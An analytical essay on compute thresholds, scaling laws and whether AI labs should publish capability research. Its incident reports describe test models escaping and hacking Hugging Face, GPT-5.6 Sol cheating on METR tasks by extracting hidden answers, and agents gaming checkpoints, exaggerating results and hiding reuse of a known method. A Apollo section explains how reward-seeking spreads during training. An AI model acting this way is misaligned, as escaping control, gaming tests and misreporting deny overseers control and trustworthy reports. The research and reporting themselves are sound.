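Defenders concede much of this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped the state's law, calls thresholds imperfect because most risks vary continuously, and describes them as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. "Beyond Training" still calls compute useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests for dangerous abilities miss failures nobody has thought of, whereas compute is an objective number that regulators can use early.

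Regulators can also change the threshold. The European Commission can update its own without the full approval of parliament. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to revise the state's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that a rule will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and an index that combines compute with measures of performance. Both would follow the technology better than a fixed number. But a developer could no longer tell before training whether the rules would apply, because it cannot know then what its rivals will release that year or how its own model will perform.

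Compute thresholds seem better suited to deciding whom to examine first, as their defenders argue, than to judging how dangerous a model is, which is Hooker's objection. The EU's rules partly reflect this, since the Commission can designate a model like R1 before it crosses the threshold. The defenders' weakest claim is that compute is objective, because regulators depend on figures that companies report themselves. "Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute" found no independent technical system for checking those figures.

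### Whether private briefings would have been enough

Laboratories could have explained the scaling laws to governments privately without revealing them to competitors. The first major compute thresholds date from late 2023, nearly four years after OpenAI's paper, so a briefing in 2022 would have been early enough. By then GPT-3 had also shown everybody that larger models could do more.

A briefing would have been better than a paper for telling officials about a particular model. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI could have told them what it expected of the model and given them the compute figures it never published. Officials preparing for a new model need that kind of detail more than they need a general formula.

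But officials would have struggled to check what a company told them. Hooker notes that governments are severely short of technical staff with AI experience. A briefing based on OpenAI's 2020 paper would have passed on its mistaken rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, without giving other laboratories the chance to correct it. The mistake would have misled anyone predicting the size of future models or when training text would run out, though it would not have affected a threshold based on total compute.

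Legislators also have to defend a rule in public. If only a few companies had known why compute mattered, their competitors could have dismissed a threshold as a trick to hold them back, and independent researchers could not have settled the argument. An American company might also have briefed US officials but not the EU, which set the stricter threshold.

Publication therefore helped regulators in a way that briefings could not easily have matched, but they did not need that help in 2020. If OpenAI had waited two years, the laws would still have been public before anyone drafted the thresholds. The benefit to regulation is a good reason to publish such findings eventually, but it does little to justify publishing these so early.

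### What companies did differently

The clearest effect of the rules has been on documentation. Large developers covered by California's law must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill set no particular standard for these documents. Developers only had to describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

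Supporters reply that this was the purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules while the technology is changing too fast for detailed ones. Outsiders can also hold a company to the commitments it publishes. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

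California's AI safety law, SB 53, failed in a more important case in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the state's disclosure rules did not apply and that OpenAI revealed the attack itself. Pho (2026) wrote in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That threshold generally concerns injuries or damage, so a different limit on training compute would probably not have helped.

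OpenAI had lobbied against the law in 2025. After the attack, it asked California to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation as well. It also paused some internal work on its Astra model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The pause is the most definite change in a company's conduct in the record, but OpenAI made it because Astra had reached the company's own danger level for cyberattacks, not because of a compute threshold or a scaling law.

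California may soon rely less on what AI companies choose to document. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state recommended setting its own baseline standards for all AI companies, requiring independent tests throughout training and deployment, and giving itself the power to order an emergency shutdown.

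## Estimating how much a single publication mattered

Researchers can measure how much compute a published method saves, which puts a rough upper limit on how much earlier AI arrived because of the paper. Nobody can observe the actual figure, which depends on how soon somebody else would have found the same method. The best evidence on that comes from outside AI.

### How much compute a method saves

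The compute-equivalent gain of a method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If a company needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach a loss that used to take 10²², the gain is ten. The gain can vary with the budget, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a function of compute:

performance of the old method with C = performance of the new method with C / gain(C)

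A group of researchers, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied which inventions had reduced the compute needed to train language models between 2012 and 2023. They compared newer and older versions of a small transformer's parts, one part at a time. Most of the newer parts cut the compute by less than half. The savings also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an older recurrent network, but the group measured it as 7.9 times as efficient.

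In experiments with recurrent networks and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Loss above the irreducible minimum fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for the recurrent network and C^−0.093 for the transformer, where C is training compute. Extrapolating these trends gave the transformer a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute budgets and a 352-fold gain at 2023 budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

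The other large gain came from DeepMind's compute-optimal rule. The group estimated it without training any models. They assumed DeepMind's formula for loss was correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following OpenAI's 2020 rule. At 2023 budgets, the gain was a factor of 3.7.

All the other changes contributed a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, their logarithms add up, so each invention can be assigned a share of the total. The logarithms are 2.55 for 352, 0.57 for 3.7 and 3.53 for 3,360, so the transformer and the compute-optimal rule together account for 88 per cent.

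These figures are very uncertain because the 2023 budgets were tens of thousands of times larger than that of any run in the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted one formula to the published results of about 230 models and got a very different answer. They estimated all progress from 2014 to 2023 at a factor of about 22,000, but the transformer's gain at only 9.6, with a 90 per cent range of 4.3 to 34.5. They also cautioned that none of their data showed a saving close to 22,000.

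### From compute to time

The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. A developer without a new method could therefore match it by waiting for its budget to grow:

years of growth = log(gain) / log(4.1)

| Publication | Basis of the estimate | Gain | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 budgets | 352 | 4.2 years |
| Transformer | Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 budgets | 77 | 3.1 years |
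| Transformer | Ho and colleagues | 9.6 | 1.6 years |
| Compute-optimal rule | Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 budgets | 3.7 | 11 months |
| Compute-optimal rule | The same, with Epoch AI's corrected constants | 2.4 | 7 months |

The last row corrects for the faulty constants in DeepMind's original formula, which the MIT group used. Even seven months may be an overestimate, since developers did not follow OpenAI's rule strictly. The compute wasted in training GPT-3 equaled only about four months of growth.

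These times are upper limits on acceleration because they leave out the chance that someone else would have found the method, or a partial substitute, while budgets grew. Facebook's translation system of May 2017 was a partial substitute for the transformer. The times also measure the value of having the method, not of publishing it.

The ceilings hold only if spending would have grown just as fast without the method. Companies might have been less willing to pay for larger recurrent networks, which improve more slowly with scale. Recurrent networks are also hard to spread over thousands of chips, which a count of operations doesn't reflect. If budgets had grown only twofold a year, a 77-fold gain would have taken more than six years of budget growth to match.

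### The wait for rediscovery

A simple model gives the other half of the estimate. Suppose that k teams could find a result, and that each has the same chance p of doing so in any year, independently of the others. Then:

chance that nobody has found it after t years = (1 − p)^(k × t)

average wait = 1 / (−k × ln(1 − p))

When p is small, the average wait is close to 1 / (k × p). A withheld result stops mattering once somebody rediscovers it or once budgets have grown enough to make up for it, whichever comes first. For a capability that developers could otherwise have reached straight away, this gives:

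expected delay = average wait × (1 − e^(−ceiling / average wait))

The table assumes that each team has a 10 per cent chance a year. The ceilings are 3.1 years for the transformer, using the 2017 gain, and 11 months for the compute-optimal rule.

| Teams | Chance of rediscovery within a year | Average wait | Expected delay, transformer | Expected delay, compute-optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
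| 2 | 19% | 4.7 years | 2.3 years | 10 months |
| 5 | 41% | 1.9 years | 1.5 years | 9 months |
| 10 | 65% | 11 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 20 | 88% | 6 months | 6 months | 5 months |

With 20 teams, the two delays are almost the same, although one method saves about 20 times as much compute as the other. The number of capable teams then matters far more than the size of the gain. The gain of 352 is also less relevant than it looks, because it would have applied only if the transformer had stayed unknown until 2023, and with five teams the chance of that is about 4 per cent.

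Nobody knows the right values of k, the number of teams, and p, each team's chance of success in a given year. Ben Cottier guessed that another group would have needed about six months to match GPT-3 or find the scaling laws, which corresponds to 19 teams with a 10 per cent chance each per year. The historical record is only a weak guide. The parts of the transformer were public for about two years before Google combined them. A wait at least that long would happen 35 per cent of the time with five such teams and 12 per cent of the time with ten, so this example makes a very short wait less likely but does not rule it out.

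The model also leaves out factors that would change the answer. Chips get cheaper, so p tends to rise over time. Teams read the same papers and hire from one another, so their chances are not independent, and they may all overlook the same idea. A team that rediscovers a secret may also keep it secret, so the rest of the field would still have to wait.

### Simultaneous discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently. Of the 264 such cases he studied with Elinor Barber, 179 involved two people or groups, 51 involved three, and the rest involved more. Merton thought that even discoveries with a single known discoverer would usually have been made by others, because scientists drop a project when they read that somebody else has finished it.

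That argument makes long delays look unlikely, but Merton's figures on timing suggest they are not rare. About a fifth of the repeated discoveries fell within a single year, and about a third were spread over ten years or more. If the chance of a repeat were the same every year, and a fifth arrived in the first year, only about a tenth should have taken longer than ten. Discoveries apparently differed in how soon someone else would have made them, and some were far ahead of their time.

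The list also contains only discoveries that somebody repeated. The psychologist Dean Simonton later showed that chance alone could produce a similar pattern. If the number of independent discoverers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare events, the ratio of 51 triple discoveries to 179 double ones implies an average of about 0.85 discoverers. In that case, 63 per cent of discoveries would have only one discoverer. Merton could reply that publication had stopped other people from making the same discoveries, and the counts are not enough to tell which of them is right.

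Modern AI is probably closer to Merton's ripe cases, because many well-funded teams work on the same problems with the same tools. But the two apparently separate discoveries of chain-of-thought prompting came 17 months apart, so a second discovery can still take more than a year.

### Secrecy and isolation in other sciences

Historians of science have a few cases in which somebody cut off the flow of knowledge. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep secret more than 11,000 patent applications, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used these orders to study how secrecy affects later inventions.

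Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret and public patents would mislead. Gross instead used the orders' shared end date, which meant that earlier applications were kept secret longer. A secret application from 1940 or 1941 typically waited about two and a half years longer for its patent than a public one of the same type and year, while one from 1945 waited hardly any longer. This let him test whether longer secrecy did more harm, again relative to public patents of the same type and year.

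Secrecy reduced follow-up invention for firms outside the government's wartime research programme. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited by a later patent than those from 1940, which had stayed secret longer. The programme's contractors, who could ask permission to share their inventions, showed no such effect. The loss appeared among patents filed three to four years later and then faded, which Gross interprets as a lost generation of follow-up inventions rather than a permanent gap.

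The orders were also effective at keeping inventions secret. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945. At the chemical company Du Pont, almost none of the chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 product catalogues, but by 1949 they appeared as often as terms from patents that had not been secret.

This supports the idea that withholding a result mostly delays the work others build on it. But AI companies could hardly recreate these conditions. Anyone who disclosed one of these inventions risked two years in prison, and the orders could block sales of a product as well as publication of its description. An AI company that withholds a paper usually still sells the product, and its employees can leave for a rival.

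The First World War is a test of the opposite case, in which scientists lost access to other people's results. After 1914, Allied scientists and those in Germany and its partners stopped exchanging journals and attending the same conferences, and the Allies continued this separation as a boycott until 1926. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library 26 days after publication. By 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100.

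*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) found that the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent relative to research from home. Citations to the enemy's pre-war work did not fall in this way, so the scientists were probably unaware of the new results rather than refusing to cite them.

The three economists measured the damage by comparing scientists who had relied on leading research from the other camp with those who had relied on research from home. American biochemists had depended heavily on German research, and American biologists much less. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers in leading journals fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the most cited 1 per cent of research lost at least twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3 or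 5 per cent. In absolute terms, the more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much as the less productive half.

Iaria and colleagues' results suggest that a few outstanding papers help rivals far more than a stream of ordinary ones, and that the most skilled rivals benefit most. This weakens the argument that the transformer paper made little difference because strong laboratories could have progressed without it. But the boycott cut off almost all research from one side, and the biochemists still produced about 70 per cent of what they otherwise would have, so a year's work took about 17 months. Withholding one paper should usually slow a field by much less.

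### What company secrets are worth

Data on recent models offer a more direct way to value secrets. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected the training compute and test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The test, MMLU-Pro, is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They fitted this equation:

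log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + effect of release period + effect of company + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The release-period effect captures methods that spread through the whole field, and the company effect captures a company's lasting advantages. Across all models, compute explained 32 per cent of the differences in scores, company-specific technique 14 per cent and shared progress about 7 per cent. The remaining 47 per cent came from differences between individual models, even within one company.

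The balance was different among the best models, where compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The study compares the top model at the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top one at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds | Equivalent change in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | 5,000 times |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | 7.5 times |
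| Company-specific technique | +0.3 | About 2 times |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 | About one forty-fifth |

With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, shared progress equalled about 17 months of that growth, and OpenAI's technical advantage over Meta equalled about seven. A frontier lab could therefore make up for a rival's secrets fairly quickly if it could keep buying chips. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

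Private techniques helped companies more when they were making small, cheap models. Small developers would need about 60 times Microsoft's compute to match its results, but only 2.3 times DeepSeek's compute to match DeepSeek's. Among the main developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, and shared and private techniques contributed about equally to the drop. Because these private advantages persisted, the study concludes that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume.

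However, the company effect includes better data, good engineering and training on a stronger model's answers, as well as unpublished ideas. The compute figures for the largest closed models are also outsiders' estimates, although removing them did not change the overall pattern.

These percentages cannot show that papers mattered little. Nearly all the models are transformers, so the transformer explains almost none of the differences between them, however much it improved them all. The equation also counts everything that larger budgets achieved as an effect of compute, even though GPT-3 and the scaling laws helped persuade companies to increase those budgets.

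### Whether leaders or followers gain more

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of more efficient training. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can get more performance from its existing budget (the performance effect).

In a hypothetical example, a leader spends $1 billion on a model and a follower spends $10 million. A new method then makes training ten times as efficient. The follower can now build what used to cost $100 million, but the leader can build what would have cost $10 billion. The follower has moved closer to the leader's old model, and the leader still has 100 times as much effective compute as the follower.

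Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders usually reach new abilities, including dangerous ones, first, and that others follow as costs fall. Followers can catch up when better performance stops being useful. For instance, a voice-controlled device that only has to recognise a fixed list of commands gains nothing from understanding rarer words.

Their model assumes that everybody benefits equally from a better method. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, publishing the transformer helped developers with large budgets more. A group training tiny models gained a factor of about eight, while a company with a typical 2023 budget gained a factor of hundreds. Both could read the paper, but it probably widened the gap between them.

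Whether followers seem to catch up also depends on the performance measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, the gap between a leader and a follower eventually shrinks towards zero, even if the leader's compute grows much faster. On a measure without a limit, such as the length of the tasks that a model can complete, the gap may last or grow.

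For example, a follower that scores 90 per cent when the leader scores 99 is nine points behind and makes ten times as many mistakes. If they later reach 99 and 99.99 per cent, the gap is less than one point, but the follower makes 100 times as many mistakes. A company that needs a model to work unsupervised for days would care about the difference in mistakes.

### What no method captures

Measurements of compute-equivalent gain work best for methods that lower the loss in pre-training, so they miss most of the value of RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, or about 20 months of growth. But reasoning models also cost much more to run, and the estimate does not separate the effect of Google's 2022 paper from that of OpenAI's later research.

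A paper's effects on belief and spending are even harder to measure. The direct gain from the 2020 scaling laws may have been zero or negative, in which case any acceleration they caused must have come through spending. Estimates of this kind of influence, such as the share of AI investment attributable to ChatGPT, depend on guesses about what investors would otherwise have done.

Progress inside the laboratories is also largely hidden. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives one public measure, a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss. The paper lists efficiency growth within AI companies among the biggest unknowns and calls for the companies to publish it. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how often a published result was new to the leading laboratories, or how many had already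 found it and not disclosed it.

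## Publishing findings that help forecast AI progress

Findings that let people predict how AI's abilities will grow with resources or time are awkward to publish. Officials could use OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws to anticipate larger models, but rivals could use them to justify building those models. Three findings from 2025 and 2026 present the same problem, though they would help rivals to very different degrees.

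### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

By 2025 developers were rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning, but they had no public formula for what they would get in return. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to supply one. Working at Meta, they used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly to train a model with eight billion parameters on maths problems. They fitted this curve to the share of new problems that the model solved:

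pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The ceiling matters because a method that improves quickly may also stop improving early. In this invented example, both methods start at 30 per cent and B is 1:

| Chip-hours | Method with a 60% ceiling, M = 4,000 | Method with a 50% ceiling, M = 1,000 |
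|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36% | 40% |
| 4,000 | 45% | 46% |
| 16,000 | 54% | 49% |
| 100,000 | 59% | 50% |

A team that compares two training methods at 1,000 chip-hours can choose the one that does worse in longer runs. Khatri and colleagues found methods whose ranking reversed like this, and could often tell from the early part of a run which would do better. In their longest run, they fitted a curve to results from the first 50,000 chip-hours and closely predicted results for the next 50,000.

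They also published a recipe, ScaleRL, which combines methods that other groups had already described. One of these, from the Chinese company MiniMax, does the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely. In their tests it raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Many other popular adjustments changed how fast a model improved but hardly affected its ceiling. Using a bigger model helped most. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since expanded), a much larger model matched the small one's performance using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

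Any group with a decent base model could use this recipe without repeating the experiments behind it, which would have cost $1.6 million at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. Khatri and colleagues said they did the work partly to widen access, because dependence on huge experiments "sidelines most of the academic community". The recipe only partly solves that problem. Lambert (2026) warned in a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, that complete post-training at the frontier was quickly moving out of reach because of the resources it takes.

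The leading AI companies probably learned less from published findings. OpenAI published two charts of o1's improvement in September 2024, then used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3. A company planning to use that much compute had a strong reason to fit its own scaling curves first.

The formula is also less useful for forecasting than the scaling laws for pre-training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the ceiling usually becomes visible only late in training, after more compute than most groups can afford, and that a straight line against the logarithm of compute also fits the earlier part well. Both the formula and the line predicted maths results reliably up to about twice the compute they were fitted on, but did worse on coding and planning. By contrast, OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss from models with a ten-thousandth of its compute.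 Such short-range predictions from the formula help developers choose between methods, but give officials very little warning.

### The length of task that AI can finish

METR, a California research group that tests AI systems, published a different kind of forecast in March 2025. It timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI models on the same ones. In simplified form, its model of the results is:

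chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, b is a fitted constant and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes in half of attempts. If b is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the horizon would grow from one hour to an eight-hour working day in three doublings, or about 21 months.

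This trend contains no network designs or training settings, so a rival cannot build anything from it. Leading developers could already time their own models on long tasks. Publishing the trend mainly helped people outside those companies, who could now compare models from different years on an easily understood scale. Insiders use it too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cited the measure in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) when discussing how far AI can take over building AI.

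A chart showing steady exponential growth in AI capabilities gives investors a good reason to spend more. That would have been a serious worry in 2020, when few executives believed in scaling. By 2025, the largest companies were already spending so much that another reason to invest probably changed little.

Time horizons are also getting harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts. Public forecasts of this kind also rely on the cooperation of the companies they cover. OpenAI gave METR special access to the model, including its full reasoning, and OpenAI's communications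 and legal staff had to approve the published summary.

### How traits spread in training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some of a model's habits become more common during reinforcement learning. One such habit is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what its grader will reward and acts accordingly. The framework predicts that, for the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as reward-seeking.

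Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model thinks about its grader in 1 per cent of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time, and the others succeed 60 per cent of the time. If each round of training reinforces each kind of attempt in proportion to its success rate, the odds of thinking about the grader rise by a third per round. After 16 rounds, the model does it about half the time. Thinking about the grader may help on every kind of task, so it could spread more widely than a trick that works on only one.

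Much of this was already public. An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, used a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it took to become dominant, roughly following a power law. The writer warned readers not to take the details too seriously, and thanked van der Weij for comments. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also helped write the December paper, so at least two leading laboratories could learn of its findings before it was published.

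Safety researchers can use the framework to look for the training pressures that cause bad behaviour. Apollo Research wrote in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it had moved towards this subject because tests of current models cannot show what the next generation will do. A company that only wants a more capable model gains less from the framework, since it already wants strategies that carry over between tasks.

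Publication also lets outsiders check such claims. In July 2026 Apollo and OpenAI reported that as reinforcement learning went on, versions of o3 increasingly favored what they had been taught their grader would reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026), a student on a training course, tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is a reason not to assume that the effect is universal, though one failure to find it in a different model doesn't refute the original result.

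### The reasons authors and laboratories give

Academic papers on scaling usually address the risk of acceleration in a sentence or two. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) describes its indirect risk of speeding up AI as marginal and presents the work as a correction to overconfident forecasts. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that a better theory of scaling may help people write policy. Both claims are reasonable, but neither paper's statement compares the benefit to officials with the benefit to developers. Conferences do little to encourage more discussion. For example, the form completed for the first paper tells researchers that they need not mention that a general training method could help people make deepfakes faster.

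Scaling laws are of limited use to officials who want warning of a dangerous new ability, because they may not predict a sharp change in performance before it happens. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a formula that joins several power laws so that it can follow a curve whose slope changes suddenly. On 75 per cent of the language tasks tested, it made better predictions than any of the older formulas. But when a model was learning to add four-digit numbers, its performance changed sharply at around 415 training examples, and the formula could predict the rest of the curve only with data from runs of at least 720 examples.

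OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important. OpenAI still published its forecast, from which rivals could learn that scaling remained predictable.

In a statement of its views that same month, Anthropic said that it generally does not publish research on making AI more capable because it does not want to speed up progress. It added that in 2022 it had kept the first version of Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. Withholding research also keeps it from competitors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the policy is due to caution. Anthropic can still speed up progress by selling Claude models, because each one shows rivals what is possible.

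### Questions for deciding what to publish

Four questions separate these cases better than the label "capabilities research" does:

| Question | Reinforcement learning curves | METR's time horizon | Trait framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a rival get a direction or a recipe? | A recipe, and a way to compare recipes | A direction | Neither, for the most part |
| How much compute does it take to use? | Thousands of chip-hours | None to read the trend, a leading model's worth to extend it | A reinforcement learning run |
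| How soon would others find it? | Large developers probably had versions of it | Leading developers could measure their own models | The main idea was already public |
| Who gains most? | Followers and universities | Officials and forecasters | Safety researchers |

In 2020, publishing evidence that scaling works helped rivals more than publishing detailed training methods would have, because the strongest rivals had the skill to train large models but weren't convinced it was worth doing. Every large developer now believes in scaling, so publishing the methods is more likely to make a difference.

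People who favour publishing can argue that secrecy mostly keeps findings from officials, academics and safety researchers, since the companies with the most chips have usually discovered them already. Publication also lets others correct a forecast, as DeepMind corrected OpenAI's. A government that relied on unpublished scaling curves would have to trust the companies it was trying to regulate.

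The case for holding back is that rivals can act on a paper within months, while legislators take years, so a short delay would matter little to officials but might slow rivals considerably. Waiting also leaves the option of publishing later, while publication can't be undone. Beyond its direct uses, a formula that makes results predictable helps companies raise money, since investors will pay more for a result they can expect.

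The case for publishing seems stronger for METR's measure and the trait framework, because outsiders gain a lot and rivals get little they can build with. The case is less clear for the reinforcement learning curves. Khatri and colleagues could have published the curve, along with the warning that comparisons using little compute mislead, and withheld ScaleRL for six months, as DeepMind has done with some of its papers. But all the parts of ScaleRL were already public, so the delay would probably have achieved little.

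### Whether AI-run research shortens the life of a secret

AI systems that can do research could shorten the time a withheld method stays secret, but they would reduce its owner's lead only if they sped up rediscovery more than other research. Suppose that five teams each have a 10 per cent chance a year of finding the method, which makes the average wait until one of them does 1.9 years. If AI agents triple the rate at which every team tests ideas, the wait falls to under eight months. But if all other research also becomes three times as fast, the owner gets as much done in that time as it would have in 1.9 years, so its lead is just as large.

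*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI directly tested, in October 2026, whether AI models could rediscover a recent training technique. Epoch AI chose self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had been trained on the SDPO paper, to invent a technique that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access.

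Neither model came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of it, apparently by copying older methods, but only 15 per cent after allowing for how much its technique slowed training. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance gave them a better score, which Fable 5 privately described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups exaggerated the results and how new the ideas were, so a laboratory would have to check everything they reported.

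GPT-6 Astra had probably learned about SDPO in training, and it got the best score by partly rebuilding the method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 did not match the original score even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. This suggests that using a published method takes skill as well as knowledge of the method, at least for an AI agent working alone.

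The test covered only one technique and had a small budget, less than 1 per cent of what Khatri and colleagues used. Epoch AI also compared the agents with a successful paper rather than with other human teams starting from the same point, most of which might also have failed. A real rival would have people directing the agents. The result is good evidence that these models could not rediscover a method on their own with a small budget in 2026, but much weaker evidence about how long a large laboratory would take to rediscover an unpublished method.

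AI agents do better at research when they can measure success quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduced ten known faults, such as deception, in small models. Each experiment took about half an hour on one chip. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, however, reports that agents still lack creativity and judgement, among other things, when a project has no quick measure of success.

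Improvements to training are somewhere in between. The forum post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Two older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, mostly adjusted the length of training, but Fable introduced new ideas. Prime Intellect, an AI company, set agents a similar task with a small language model. The agents knew that a better method existed and had to find it, which is roughly the position of a company that has seen a rival's product but not its paper. If agents become good at this kind of search, knowing that a better method exists will help rivals more than it used to, and a laboratory that wants to protect a method may have to keep its results secret as well.

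AI models can also learn methods from the papers that laboratories publish, so a developer's agents can now use a published method even if nobody on its staff has read the paper. The SDPO paper came out in January 2026, and by October Epoch AI had found signs that two commercial models had memorised its details.
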